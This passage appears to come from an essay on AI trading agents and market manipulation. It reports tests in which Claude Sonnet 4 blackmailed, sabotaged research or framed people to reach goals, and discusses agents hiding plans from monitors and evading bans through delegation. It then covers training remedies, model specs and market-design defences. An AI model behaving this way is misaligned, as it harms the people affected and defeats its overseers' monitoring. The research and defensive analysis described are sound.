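In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time on average. Anthropic's researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training cases also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

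The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a careful answer. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of cases with reasons. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, where training on cases like the test had helped less.

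This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on examples of an agent refusing trade B. A model may learn more from conversations in which a customer asks about raising a closing price and the model explains who would pay for it. In the experiments, the model gave those explanations in its answers to the user, not in its private reasoning, so a developer could use the method without training the agent to hide its plans in its notes.

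None of the experiments involved a market, though, and the dilemmas had answers that few people would dispute. The quality of the advice also depended on a written standard. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. A developer would need a similarly clear text about manipulation, and to make it clear on trade A, the developer would have to take a side. The developer could instead use the text to explain why people disagree and to instruct the agent to refer such trades.

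Such training also has limits. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found only that some training carries over better than other training. A model that gives excellent advice about closing prices might still push one when it places orders for a customer. The developer has to test for this with orders, contracts and prices that respond to the model's trades. Reading the model's notes may become less informative, since Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

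### Judgement where the instructions run out

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models run the agents at Robinhood, both now rely more on judgement. Claude's earlier constitution emphasised explicit principles and guardrails over judging each situation, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The current one gives reasons for its guidance. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes this approach as more likely to cultivate good values in training.

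OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but must still follow what people intend and accept human oversight. The central passage, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should point out what the user may have overlooked, ask when a request is unclear, and leave the decision to the user.

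That is good advice when the user bears the consequences. An agent should tell a customer that buying at the close may cost more than buying in the morning. But manipulation harms other people, and clarifying the request doesn't prevent that harm if the customer replies that they want to raise the closing price.

The Spec has a separate value for harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The fund in trade D can foresee that its purchases will raise the closing price, so a model would have to consider that effect even though the fund doesn't want it. This value is broader than the jury instructions in Phillips's case, which distinguished foresight from purpose. It requires the model to give the effect some weight but doesn't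 specify how much.

Mowshowitz also notices that OpenAI has moved its guidance on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. For a trading agent, price impact is the side effect, and the user may profit from it. Users still can't override OpenAI's rules about illegal conduct, but those rules help least where the law is unclear. Another addition is more useful here. It bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent couldn't avoid a ban on trade B by asking other agents to place the orders.

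Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Guidance on manipulation would have the same fault if every example resembled trade B. It should put B beside D, where the orders are identical but the reasons differ, and show what the agent should ask before it acts. Even good guidance may take time to have an effect. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

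### Making the definition matter less

Exchanges and the people who write contracts can also make manipulation less profitable, so that less depends on how an agent interprets the word. The simplest change is to settle contracts on a price that is harder to move. If the contract in trade B paid according to the average price over a 390-minute trading day, a five-minute push of $0.30 would raise that average by less than half a cent. The trader would gain about $385 on the contract and still lose $5,000 on the shares. Averaging gives less protection when the false price fades slowly. If a trader bought in the morning and the effect on the price lasted until the close, the average would rise much more.

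An average can also lag behind the current price. Suppose good news raises a share from $50 to $60 an hour before the close. The day's average is then only about $51.54, and a mutual fund that valued its holdings at the average would undercharge new investors at the expense of existing ones. A fund that has promised its investors the benchmark price also has to spread its trades over the whole window, which is harder when the window is longer. The administrator of the main daily currency benchmark accepted some of these drawbacks in 2015, when it widened the window from one minute to five after a manipulation scandal.

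A batch auction collects orders for a period and executes them at a single price, chosen so that purchases equal sales. Many exchanges already set their closing prices this way. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges run such auctions continually, mainly to end the race among high-frequency traders to react first. An auction brings together buyers and sellers who would otherwise arrive at different moments, so moving the price usually takes a larger order.

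That raises the cost of trade B without necessarily making it unprofitable. If the auction had five times the depth, a push of $0.30 would cost $25,000 instead of $5,000, but the contract would still gain $30,000. With proportional price impact, the trader would do best with a smaller push of $0.18, which would cost $9,000 while the contract gained $18,000. Auctions also make everybody wait. A trader hedging a position in another market doesn't know the price until the auction ends, and the other market may move in the meantime. If the exchange displays orders before the auction and lets traders cancel them, a spoofer can mislead traders there too.

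A charge on cancelled orders is aimed at spoofing, and wouldn't affect any of the four test trades, because all their orders execute. Honest market makers would pay heavily, since they cancel whenever prices change. If a market maker cancels twenty orders for every 100 shares it trades, a charge of ten cents per cancellation adds two cents a share to its costs, which it will recover by widening the gap between bid and offer. France and Italy introduced narrower charges in 2012 and 2013, aimed at high-frequency traders that cancel a large share of their orders within a fraction of a second. Charges like these spare slower market makers, but a spoofer can avoid them by leaving orders in the book until the time limit has passed.
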